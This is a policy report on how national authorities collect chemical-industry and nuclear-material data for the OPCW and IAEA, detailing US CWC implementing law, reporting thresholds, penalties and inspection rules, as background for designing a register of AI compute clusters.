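# National authorities as intermediaries between companies and international inspectors: chemical weapons declarations, nuclear accounting and compute registers

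## Why companies report to their government and not to the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it. Nuclear safeguards are older. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check that nobody diverts their civilian nuclear material to bombs.

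For this work the two organisations need figures from inside private plants, such as how many tonnes of a precursor (an ingredient for a toxic chemical) a factory made last year, or how much uranium entered and left a fuel plant. The company reports these figures to a body of its own government, and the government reports to the OPCW or the IAEA. In this report, "two-layer reporting" means this design, and "declarant" means the company or other operator that has to report. Anyone who set up a compute register, a record of large clusters of AI chips and who operates them, would have to choose between two-layer reporting and having operators report directly to an international body.

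### Treaties bind states

The main reason is legal. A treaty creates duties for the states that join it. Chemical companies are not parties to the CWC, and the OPCW has no power to fine them, prosecute them or order them to fill in a form. On the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI* page, nine of the article's eleven paragraphs assign a right or a duty to "each State Party". The state must open the listed chemicals and facilities to verification, make a first declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, declare again every year, and give inspectors access. The other two paragraphs require the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff body, to avoid undue intrusion and forbid applying the article in a way that hampers economic or technological development.

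Article VII, on the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) from doing what the Convention forbids the state to do, and to enforce this through criminal law. Each state must also designate or establish a national authority as its "national focal point" for dealing with the OPCW and other states, and must tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

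Article VII is specific about criminal law but does not explicitly require states to make companies report. That duty follows from its general requirement to adopt "the necessary measures" together with Article VI, under which a state must declare what its factories produce and so needs to get the figures from them. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws, accordingly lists the ability to collect information from industry among the controls a state should have. The OPCW says it emphasizes national law because its verification is intrusive and reaches private chemical firms as well as government facilities.

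Nuclear safeguards obligations also fall on the state. A comprehensive safeguards agreement under the NPT follows a model text, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state first undertakes to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up and maintain what practitioners call an SSAC, a "system of accounting for and control of" that material.

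In outline, the SSAC has to provide for:

- measurements of the material that a plant receives, produces, ships, loses and still holds, with an estimate of the error in them;
- a procedure for differences between what a shipper and a receiver measured;
- physical stocktaking;
- records and reports for each "material balance area", a zone in which one can tally what came in against what went out.

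Under paragraph 7, the IAEA verifies the "findings of the State's system", partly through its own independent measurements. Paragraph 31 requires it to make full use of that system and avoid unnecessary duplication. The state therefore uses a fuel company's records to prepare its own report to the IAEA.

The CWC requires an office, while INFCIRC/153 requires a system and only implies that an office will run it. People in the field came to use "SSAC" for both the system and the office, which causes confusion. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) uses the term only for the whole system and calls the office the "State or Regional Authority with responsibility for safeguards". The label includes "regional" because some groups of states run a joint system.

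### What a state has to declare

The CWC sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's national authority (NACWC), explains that the drafters considered toxicity, past use in war and commercial value.

Schedule 1 lists nerve and blister agents such as sarin and mustard gas. They have very few peaceful uses and are subject to the tightest controls.

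Schedule 2 consists largely of precursors that industry uses in moderate amounts. A plant site must be declared if it produced, processed or consumed more than a set quantity in any of the previous three years, or is expected to in the next one. NACWC's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the annual limits as 1 kilogram for a few specially marked chemicals, 100 kilograms for the others in part A of the schedule, and 1 tonne for those in part B.

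Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The standard example is phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Whether a site must be declared depends only on how much it produces, and the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

The Convention also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make none of these scheduled chemicals but could be converted to make them. It identifies these facilities by their output of "discrete organic chemicals", a broad class that includes roughly any identifiable carbon compound, with exceptions such as hydrocarbons and explosives. A site must be declared if it synthesises more than 200 tonnes of them a year, or if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a compound that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. According to NACWC, the aim is to monitor plants that someone could easily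 misuse.

How nuclear safeguards apply to material depends on its stage of processing. They cover "source" material (natural or depleted uranium, and thorium) and "special fissionable" material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium). INFCIRC/153 excludes mining and ore processing. The full procedures start when material pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant that produced it. For earlier forms, the state mainly reports imports and exports. A hospital or university that normally uses less than one "effective kilogram" (a unit that weights material by type and enrichment) still falls under safeguards, as a "location outside facilities".

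Membership of both systems is nearly universal. NACWC counts 193 states parties to the CWC. The IAEA says a "great majority of States" have comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the NPT requires of every member without nuclear weapons. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty and have made voluntary offers instead. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the detailed procedures, but it must still run an SSAC.

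Not all members report, however. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that had filed for 2024 by the end of March 2026. Eleven of them sent "nil" declarations. The other 90 had something to declare, and 21 of those missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. Many of the 92 members not on the list presumably have no declarable chemicals, but an outsider cannot tell from the list alone which of them have nothing to report and which never checked.

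### Named sites and national totals

A government can pass on a chemical company's data in two forms. Facility-level data identify the plant, its address and the chemical it made. Aggregate national data are country totals for a chemical's production, use and trade, which the government compiles from many companies' figures.

The OPCW lists facility declarations and aggregate national data in separate columns. For 2024, the United States had entries under all seven headings, which run from Schedule 1 facilities to the list of other chemical production facilities. Sri Lanka and Panama filed only aggregate data on Schedule 3 chemicals. A country can have only aggregate data to file if it imports such a chemical but makes none.

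British figures give a sense of the proportions. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) counts the organisations that declared in 2025, for activities in 2024:

| Type of declaration | UK organisations |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | 66 |
| Aggregate national data | 253 |

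The 253 handled Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals in amounts below the limits for declaring a site, and Britain passes their figures on only as part of a total. Britain sets no minimum quantity for this reporting, so even small users report. The OPCW receives nine organisations' Schedule 2 activities site by site, while only the British government sees the individual figures for the much larger group. The British report and the OPCW's table both date the filing to 18 March 2025, and the table has a nil entry for Schedule 3 plant sites.

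The nuclear system relies much more heavily on facility-level data. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to report how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area, which it could not do if states sent only national totals.

### The work in the middle

An office that stands between companies and inspectors has more to do than forward mail. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) contains a checklist for national authorities, and the IAEA's guidance describes the equivalent functions for nuclear material. Side by side they look like this:

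| Task | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Find declarants | Search available data; watch industry and trade flows | Keep track of all nuclear material in the country, and of imports and exports |
| Compel | Pass laws that bind companies, with penalties | Regulate possession, handling, use and trade |
| Collect | Take in declarations from plants and traders | Take in operators' accounting reports |
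| Check | Look for discrepancies between sources | Review correctness, completeness and format |
| Merge | Add up company figures into national totals | Combine what several ministries know for the wider declarations under an Additional Protocol |
| Transmit | File with the OPCW by fixed annual deadlines | Send reports by mail or secure electronic channel |
| Answer queries | Explain late or incomplete declarations and mismatched trade figures | Resolve questions and inconsistencies |
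| Host inspectors | Prepare the site and receive the team | Arrange access to facilities and other locations |

(An Additional Protocol is a supplement to a safeguards agreement. Under it a state also declares nuclear-related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as some research and equipment manufacture, and grants wider access.)

The OPCW's checklist divides these tasks into obligations and best practices. Adopting control measures, submitting declarations and receiving inspections are obligations. Using all available data to find declarable activities, and catching discrepancies before submission, are best practices. The checklist has no legal force of its own, but the division suggests how far the quality of the data depends on the diligence of each national office. The IAEA uses stricter wording on the equivalent point, saying that the authority "must" evaluate operators'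 information for correctness and completeness before sending it on, though this text is also guidance.

The state that compiles the evidence is also the party under verification, so a government that wanted to hide a plant could leave it out. Both treaties provide for inspections to address this. The IAEA's governing board went further in February 1992, when it affirmed that the agency has the right and the obligation to verify that declarations are complete as well as accurate. The IAEA concedes that the basic agreement gives it limited tools for finding undeclared material, which is why the Additional Protocol exists. The international body still has to look for itself under two-layer reporting, but it gets a set of claims to test and a counterpart with legal power over the company.

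### One office or several

Neither treaty prescribes how a government should organise this. The OPCW describes two patterns for the CWC: a central body that covers every aspect of the Convention, or a liaison office that connects the OPCW to the ministries that do the work. One or two people inside an existing ministry may be enough for a state with little declarable industry, while a state with a large declarable industry may need a standalone agency.

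Britain's system is among the more centralised. Its national authority sits in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and deals with about 350 organisations a year. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply the information the minister requests and to admit OPCW inspectors. The same office runs the database in which they file and submits the national declarations. According to the department's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, it also facilitates the inspections and licenses the use of particularly toxic chemicals. Export licensing, though, involves a unit in another department.

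India set up its national authority in the Cabinet Secretariat in 1997. Companies file with the authority online, and by statute it prepares the declarations to the OPCW itself. Parliament passed the Act that gives the authority its present powers in 2000, but the Act took effect only on 1 July 2005, about eight years after the authority was set up. A company that sells a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the Convention also needs a licence from the foreign trade directorate, and must notify two ministries as well as the national authority.

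Finland's foreign ministry assigns national authority tasks to VERIFIN, an institute in the University of Helsinki's chemistry department. According to VERIFIN's *National authority* page, the institute informs companies about the Convention, collects the industry's data, prepares the declarations and escorts the inspectors, while other Finnish authorities handle some of the remaining tasks. VERIFIN is also one of the OPCW's designated laboratories, so the people who read a company's declaration work alongside chemists who can analyse a sample. In the United States, the Commerce Department collects the companies' data and the State Department handles the diplomacy.

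## The US statute and the Commerce Department's regulations

The United States ratified the CWC on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. To collect figures from chemical companies, the government also needed a statute from Congress, an executive order to divide up the work, and regulations from the Commerce Department. These steps took until the end of 1999, and the first American industry declaration reached the OPCW almost three years late.

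### From ratification to regulations

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act became law on 21 October 1998 as one division of a large spending bill. It authorises the government to require declarations and other reports from the chemical industry, and to require access for inspectors. It doesn't settle which agencies write the rules. As the text in FAS's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* shows, Congress left that to the president, who had to name them by executive order. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, which keeps a copy of the Act online.)

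President Clinton issued Executive Order 13128 on 25 June 1999, giving Commerce the authority to issue regulations, obtain and execute warrants, and help companies facing inspection. The department's Bureau of Export Administration, which became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002, handled this work. It published draft regulations in July 1999 and received comments from 18 respondents. On 30 December it issued the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), or CWCR, as an "interim rule", which bound companies from that day while the bureau took further comments.

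The interim rule stood for more than six years before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) issued a final rule. The final rule removed the requirement for one-off declarations about the 1990s, which companies had already filed, and gave BIS explicit authority to question any company about its compliance. Later amendments have mostly followed OPCW decisions. In January 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) updated the regulations to include recent additions to Schedule 1. A rule in the Federal Register (2023) then lowered the concentration at which a company must count certain Schedule 2 chemicals in a mixture, to match a limit that the OPCW's members had agreed on. As of late April 2026, the text of the Schedule 2 rules showed no later amendment.

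### The late declaration

The first American declaration was due at the end of May 1997 under Article VI's 30-day rule. *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, an early 2000 article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows these treaties, gives the deadline for industry data as July 1997. The United States missed both dates. It filed in April 2000, and until then it was in "technical noncompliance", in the words of *Chemical and biological weapon*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

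The Arms Control Association blames "bureaucratic wrangling" between US agencies for the delay, but this appears to be only part of the explanation. The Act came eighteen months after ratification, the executive order eight months after the Act, and the regulations another six months later. About half of the delay therefore occurred before any agency had a statute to implement.

Companies then had three months, until 30 March 2000, to send Commerce an initial declaration together with annual ones for 1997, 1998 and 1999. Plants that handled Schedule 2 chemicals had to cover the years back to 1994. Any plant that had made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons at any time since the start of 1946 had to declare that as well.

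The US submission was still incomplete when Commerce announced it on 8 May. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), the OPCW would inspect 84 sites that handled the most sensitive chemicals. Commerce was still processing information on an estimated 475 other sites that made less sensitive organic chemicals.

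When the delay made it clear that the inspections of American plants planned for 1999 would not happen, the OPCW moved some of them to other countries. Those countries' governments resented that their chemical industries were being inspected more than the American one. By May 2000 the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections outside the United States, including some at foreign subsidiaries of US companies. It could not bypass the US government and ask the companies' head offices for the data. Under two-layer reporting, one government's failure to legislate can leave inspectors without data on a whole national industry.

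The regulations did not end the friction. Commerce told the OPCW that, for lack of money and staff, it would host fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted. It would receive only one team at a time. It also would not support industry inspections within a week of each other, saying it had to protect companies' proprietary information. Goldman, a Commerce official whose office ran the programme, reported in 2002 that the office was processing more than 700 declarations a year and had hosted 35 inspections since May 2000, which works out at roughly 15 inspections a year.

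### State, Commerce and the rest

The Act makes the State Department the US national authority, with the Secretary of State as its director. An interagency group coordinates the work. Its members are the secretaries of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the Attorney General, and any other agency heads the president adds.

The Act requires companies to submit what the national authority "may reasonably require" to supply the OPCW. The interim rule links this to a principle in the Convention's confidentiality annex that the OPCW should require only the minimum data it needs. Companies formally owe their reports to the State Department but file them with Commerce, through BIS's Treaty Compliance Division. Commerce verifies the figures, adds them up and passes them to State, which reviews them and sends them to The Hague. State also wrote its own regulation on sampling. A Commerce official leads the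 American team that escorts inspectors, and according to the Arms Control Association's article, Commerce planned to bring the FBI and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency along.

This arrangement excludes some of the most sensitive sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* exempts the facilities of the Defense and Energy departments, including those that contractors run for them. Any other federal agency can exempt its own facilities by notifying the State Department. A government building that a private company leases and uses as it likes is still covered.

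The exemption matters most for Schedule 1 chemicals. The Convention allows a state to make small amounts of them for protective purposes, such as testing defensive equipment, at no more than two approved facilities. In the United States, the Defense Department owns and operates both facilities, and the CWCR prohibit anyone else from producing Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes.

The United States must also declare these sites to the OPCW, but the CWCR do not specify how the data should be submitted. The State Department transmits the national declarations, and Defense and Energy both sit on the interagency group, so the two departments presumably send their figures to State without going through Commerce. If so, their figures do not get the arithmetic check that Commerce gives companies' declarations.

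### Who must file, and when

The facility's owner, operator or a senior manager bears the duty. The regulations define "person" to include individuals, partnerships, public institutions and foreign government bodies in the United States. They also cover trading companies, which buy and sell scheduled chemicals across the border without making them. A trading company cannot delegate this duty to its freight forwarder.

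Each company has to work out for itself whether the schedules cover its chemicals. In 1999 one respondent asked the bureau to list every covered chemical by its registry number. The bureau refused because, by a conservative estimate, the schedules cover 25,000 chemicals or more, and chemists keep making new ones. It thought the schedules were clear enough for "a qualified chemist". A company that is still unsure can write to BIS, which promises to reply within 10 working days.

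The filing itself is either a "declaration", which the government passes on to the OPCW with the site's details, or a "report" on exports and imports, which it uses only for national totals. The main limits and dates are these:

| Chemicals | Production or use that triggers a declaration | Trade that a company must report | Due dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 grams made in a year, all Schedule 1 chemicals together | Any amount, usually with 45 days' notice before shipment | 28 February for the past year; 3 September for next year's plans |
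| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kilogram of BZ, 100 kilograms of PFIB or Amiton, or 1 tonne of a part B precursor made, processed or consumed at one plant | Same amounts | Same dates |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes of a chemical made in a year | More than 30 tonnes | Same dates |
| Other discrete organic chemicals | The Convention's limits (200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | None | Once a year, for past output only |

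The Schedule 2 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, and the Schedule 3 production limit comes from its *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*. The Schedule 3 trade limit comes from *Annual reporting requirements for exports and imports* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR's *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 1 Declarations, Advance Notifications, Reports, and Amendments* gives the February date for Schedule 1. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes customs and trade rules, gives the same date for Schedule 3.

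The OPCW's own deadline is the end of March, so Commerce and State have about a month to find errors, add up the totals and submit everything.

A company applies the table's Schedule 2 limits separately to each plant and each activity. If a plant makes 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, and consumes 300 kilograms of it, the company declares nothing, since neither figure exceeds one tonne. A site with two plants that each make 900 kilograms also has nothing to declare, although together they make 1.8 tonnes. For exports and imports, however, the company counts the total for the whole site.

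Because the Schedule 2 test covers the past three years, a plant that exceeded the limit in 2024 must still file for 2025 and 2026, even if it has stopped the activity that triggered the duty. It then enters zero for that activity and leaves the other boxes blank, so that BIS can distinguish a plant that has stopped producing from one that never produced.

A company must count a part A chemical in a mixture only if it makes up at least 10 percent of the mixture, and a part B chemical only if it makes up at least 30 percent. In BIS's example, a plant that makes a mixture containing 130 kilograms of PFIB at a concentration of 12 percent has exceeded the 100-kilogram limit. At 8 percent, the same 130 kilograms would not count toward the limit. The 2023 amendment lowered the threshold for part A chemicals because a high threshold lets companies leave large amounts of a toxic chemical undeclared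 in dilute form. One of the rule's export examples is wrong or confusing, because it treats 3 kilograms of Amiton as over a limit of 1 kilogram, while the same section sets the Amiton limit at 100 kilograms.

Every declared Schedule 1 facility is subject to routine inspection, but a declared Schedule 2 site normally becomes subject to it only when it handles more than ten times the amount that triggers a declaration. New Schedule 1 facilities have the longest notice period, as they must send BIS a technical description at least 200 days before they first make more than 100 grams in a year.

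### Corrections, records and reviews

A company must amend its declaration within 15 days if the type or quantity of a declared Schedule 2 chemical changes, and within 30 days if its contact person, name or owner changes. If an inspection shows that a correction is needed, the company has 45 days from BIS's letter to make it. Typing errors that don't affect the substance can wait until the next filing.

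A company must also update its declared plans by telling BIS at least 15 days before it raises Schedule 2 production by 20 percent or more above the declared amount, or adds a new plant or chemical. The OPCW needs these updates because it inspects plants while they are running, and last September's plan may no longer be accurate.

When a plant changes owners mid-year, each owner's share of the output might fall under the limit even if the year's total does not. The regulations therefore let the old and new owners agree that one of them will file for the whole year. If the new owner does so, it must have the previous owner's records. Without such an agreement, each owner files for its own months, even if its output is below the limit, and BIS adds the two amounts. If the total is still below the limit, BIS returns both filings.

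BIS returns any filing that the regulations did not require and keeps only its own covering letter. This protects the company's trade secrets. It also means BIS holds no figures from plants that fall just below the reporting limits and file out of caution.

The CWCR require companies to keep records that support their filings, whether they file on paper or through the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can also request information without waiting for the annual filing. Under its *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*, BIS periodically asks people and facilities about their production, use and trade, and they have 30 working days to answer. A company need not create new records to respond. Because BIS can question firms that have never filed, these requests are more useful than a check on the declarations alone,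 but BIS first has to know whom to ask.

### Penalties

The Act sets two maximum civil penalties, which the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* currently puts at $48,119 and $9,624 per violation. PolicyRisk's *Penalties*, a summary of the statute, gives the original amounts as $25,000 and $5,000. The larger penalty applies to anyone who obstructs an inspection. Each day counts as a separate violation, so ten days of obstruction could cost about $481,000. The smaller penalty applies to breaches of the Act's record-keeping section, and a missing declaration presumably falls there by elimination. The accused company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

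These are still the 2025 amounts. Agencies normally raise such penalties every year in line with October consumer prices. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director told them not to do so for 2026 because the government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 figure (Vought, 2026).

A $9,624 penalty is trivial for a large chemical company. The trade rules carry much heavier penalties. Commerce enforces the ban on importing Schedule 2 chemicals from countries outside the Convention under a separate law on economic emergencies, where the maximum penalty is $377,700, about 39 times as much. Anyone who violates the criminal ban on chemical weapons can also lose the right to export.

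### Warrants, refusals and samples

Congress attached conditions to inspections that it did not attach to the duty to report. These conditions are in sections 6724 to 6728 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title.

Before any inspection, the government must seek the consent of the person in charge of the site, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If consent is refused for a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. To get one, it must give a judge a sworn statement that the site has a duty to report, that the OPCW selected it by the Convention's procedures, and that the visit will keep to the time limits. For Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, the statement must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, it must also show that the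 visit will not bring their national total above 20 for the year. If the statement covers all the required points, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

In a challenge inspection, another member state suspects a violation and asks the OPCW to inspect a site, which can be anywhere, declared or not. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

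Two further provisions limit inspectors even when the owner cooperates. The president may deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may be sent to a laboratory abroad for analysis. The owner also decides who takes the sample, although the State Department's 1999 rule (copy on vLex) warned that failing to provide a required sample may count as obstruction.

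Other parts of the Act show that Congress was worried about industrial espionage. A company that loses trade secrets through an inspector's actions can sue the US government for compensation, because the Act waives the government's usual immunity. If the United States has been held liable for a foreign inspector's misconduct, that inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions, which also cover landing rights for private aircraft. Commerce must also certify to Congress each year whether the Convention has harmed legitimate firms that work with Schedule 1 chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security requested industry's views on 2023 in *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*.

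Of these conditions, the routine warrant probably weakens the treaty least. American law protects private premises against unreasonable searches, and no treaty can simply set that protection aside. A judge who receives a complete statement has almost no discretion, though an uncooperative owner does gain some delay.

Probable cause is a harder test to meet. A challenge inspection is meant to find out whether a suspicion is correct, and the requesting state may be relying on intelligence that it won't show an American judge. The defence of the requirement is again constitutional, since criminal warrants are meant for searches for evidence of a crime.

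The president's power to refuse has no such defence. The statute lets him withhold the access that Article VI requires at any facility in the country, in routine or challenge inspections. The only condition is that he act "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", and he judges whether he has met it. The section does not require him to offer the OPCW another way to settle its question.

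The rule on samples has a commercial rationale, since a sample can reveal how a company makes its product and American courts have little power over a laboratory in another country. But the rule also keeps American samples away from the OPCW's designated laboratories abroad, such as VERIFIN in Helsinki, so in a dispute only laboratories in the country under suspicion could examine the evidence.

The larger risk is that other members could write the same exemptions into their own laws. The United States would then be in a weak position to object if those governments turned inspectors away. The resentment over the missed inspections of 1999 suggests that members compare their own burdens with those of others.

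## How national authorities find the companies that must report

Under the US regulations, each company works out for itself whether the schedules cover its chemicals. This works only if someone at the company knows the schedules exist, and a national authority cannot question a company it does not know about.

The OPCW's *General Obligations Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (2002), a checklist for states without chemical weapons, advises new members to finish identifying companies before the treaty takes effect for them. By then, the government should know which firms import or export scheduled chemicals, which produce, process or consume them, and which plants make other discrete organic chemicals.

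A government that searches badly faces little pressure to do better. The OPCW treats a short list of "initial measures" as the legal minimum for a state with no declarable plants, and its *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) deals separately with additional measures for states that have them. A state that has overlooked its plants therefore appears to need only the minimum. The minimum does include reporting on imports and exports, which should reveal some of the traders.

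### Companies that don't know they are declarants

Canada exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons from declaring discrete organic chemicals. But a refinery that also makes MTBE, a petrol additive, must report its total production, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Declaration Guide*. MTBE contains oxygen, so it isn't a hydrocarbon. A refinery manager who knows about the exemption but overlooks the MTBE will wrongly conclude that the site has nothing to declare.

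A plant can also produce a scheduled chemical as a by-product, or as an intermediate that it uses up in the next step. The company never buys or sells it, so its invoices may not mention the chemical.

Importers are even easier to overlook, because many of them aren't chemical companies. In its guidance, the UK government asks for figures from any organisation that imported or exported a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical in the past year. Triethanolamine, a common ingredient in cosmetics, is on Schedule 3 because it can also be used to make a nitrogen mustard. Since Britain sets no minimum quantity, a cosmetics firm that imports one drum of it has to report. The government also says that supplying these figures doesn't automatically expose a firm to OPCW inspection, which may make small users less reluctant to report.

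The number of chemicals makes it harder to find the companies that must report. Some entries in the schedules define whole families of molecules, and the OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database* (2022) contains up to 35,849 individual chemicals. Only 2,143 of them, about 6 percent, were in that year's edition of the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals*, which lists the ones that states have declared. The next edition, which India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024) carries on its site, lists 2,236. The totals don't show whether industry had only just begun to make or trade the 93 extra chemicals or companies had failed to declare them for years.

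### A duty to report, with penalties

The broadest comparison of national methods, *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), is now old. It describes how different countries used their laws to obtain data from industry. Tanzman and Kellman prepared it for a seminar in Beijing in September 2000, when the Convention had 135 members, and it covers the laws of that time.

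Most of those states had chosen the simplest option and authorised an agency to collect the information however it thought appropriate. Others, such as Romania, wrote the Convention's definitions and requirements into the statute itself. A detailed statute gives a company more information for checking whether it is covered, but in both cases the company usually has to recognise this for itself.

Tanzman and Kellman thought that a reporting duty without a penalty was "merely hortatory" and that compliance would probably be insufficient. They added that a penalty helps only if the government spends money on enforcing it. The laws they compared differed in how much a company had to be at fault:

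| Country | Fault required | Maximum penalty for not reporting, as of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Intent or recklessness, without reasonable excuse | 2 years in prison for an operator that fails to keep records or report; 1 year for withholding information that the director requests |
| New Zealand | Intent or recklessness, without reasonable excuse | 1 year in prison or a fine of NZ$100,000 |
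| United Kingdom | Intent or recklessness, without reasonable excuse | A fine up to the statutory maximum |
| Germany | Negligence is enough | An administrative fine of DM 100,000 |
| Switzerland | Negligence is enough, with a lower penalty | Prison or a fine of 1 million francs; for negligence, 6 months or 100,000 francs |

Canada had the longest prison term in the comparison, up to five years for the most serious cases.

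For finding unknown declarants, the fault requirement probably matters more than the size of the penalty. A firm that has never heard of the Convention is hardly reckless, so under the first three laws it may have committed no offence. A law that punishes negligence gives a firm some reason to check whether it must declare. But no penalty can influence a company that doesn't know there is anything to check, and a heavy one may discourage a company from admitting a mistake it discovers after several years.

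### Questionnaires and written notices

Denmark's Agency for Development of Trade and Industry sent questionnaires to the enterprises affected, and a decree required them to supply the information on those questionnaires. In New Zealand, the Secretary of Foreign Affairs and Trade could send any person a written notice requiring them to provide information for the declarations. Tanzman and Kellman list Canada, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom as having similar powers.

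A questionnaire largely solves the problem of firms not knowing that they must report. Each firm that receives one has to check its chemicals and can no longer claim ignorance. Even an answer of "none" is useful, because the authority can cross the firm off its list and concentrate on the others.

The mailing list is the weak point, because an authority that writes only to chemical companies will miss firms in other industries, such as a cosmetics company with a drum of triethanolamine. Writing to every manufacturer and importer in the country means processing thousands of empty forms and following up with the firms that don't reply. A small country can perhaps manage this, but a large one needs another source to narrow the list first.

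### Permits and registration

Australia, Japan and South Africa used a stricter method. In Australia, a company needs permission before it runs a plant that handles scheduled chemicals above the limits. The Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* states that the purpose is to ensure that the director of Australia's Chemical Weapons Convention Office knows about dealings that the country must declare.

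Under the Act as passed, the permit lasts one year and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The operator estimates what the plant is likely to make, process or consume in the coming year, and applies if the amount exceeds the limit for declaration.
2. An official called the Controller reviews the application and can ask for more information. If the operator doesn't supply it in time, the application lapses.
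3. The Controller sends a recommendation to the minister, who grants or refuses the permit and can attach conditions.
4. The operator keeps records and reports to the director at set intervals. Failure to do so without a reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison.
5. If the plant will need a permit the next year as well, the operator applies for a renewal. If not, it must notify the minister, so the plant doesn't simply drop out of the records.

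Japan had a similar system in 2000, under which a manufacturer with a permit had to keep a diary of its work with the chemicals and supply it to the trade ministry by fixed dates. South Africa instead required anyone who possessed controlled goods, or was in charge of an activity involving them, to register. This rule covered warehouses and traders as well as factories.

Tanzman and Kellman acknowledged that permits could be complex and even onerous, but thought they helped identify the facilities that must report. This is an advantage over self-reporting, but a limited one, because the operator still has to apply for the permit, and a company that doesn't know it must report probably doesn't know it needs a permit either.

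Where a permit is required, a company has to consider whether its plant is covered before the year begins, when it is planning production and may be dealing with regulators anyway. Running the plant without a permit is itself illegal, and the company's lawyers, insurers and customers are more likely to ask about that than about a missing form. The Australian Act also makes a late start easier to correct. If an operator realises in June that it has needed a permit since January, and the minister grants one, the permit counts as having been in force for the whole year.

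The Australian permits have two large gaps. They don't cover discrete organic chemicals, which operators report to the minister after the year ends. In Britain, most organisations that declare a plant do so because of these chemicals. The permits also cover only the running of a facility, so a firm that just trades in Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals doesn't need one.

Tanzman and Kellman compared what the laws said but gave no figures for how many plants each method had found. Their case for permits therefore rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on a measured difference between countries such as Australia and New Zealand.

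### Customs records

Customs records can reveal an importer that has never contacted the national authority, even if it doesn't know about the Convention. Every shipment has a code from the Harmonized System (HS), the World Customs Organization's classification of goods. An authority can ask customs for a list of everyone who used the code for a particular chemical and write to those who have never filed a declaration.

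This works well when a chemical has its own customs code, as triethanolamine does (2922.15). The OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals 2022* (2022) gives the codes for the 49 Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that states traded most, based on their declarations from 1997 to 2014. It also lists names, synonyms and industrial uses, which helps officials recognise a chemical on an invoice.

But 49 is a tiny share of the 35,849 chemicals in the OPCW's database. Many of the others share a code with unrelated products, often under a heading for "other" compounds of some type. A search on such a code produces a long list of importers, most of whom have nothing to declare. The codes also change, and an authority that kept searching on an old code would miss trade recorded under the new one. The HS revision of January 2022 altered some codes, so the brochure includes a table that matches old codes to new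 ones.

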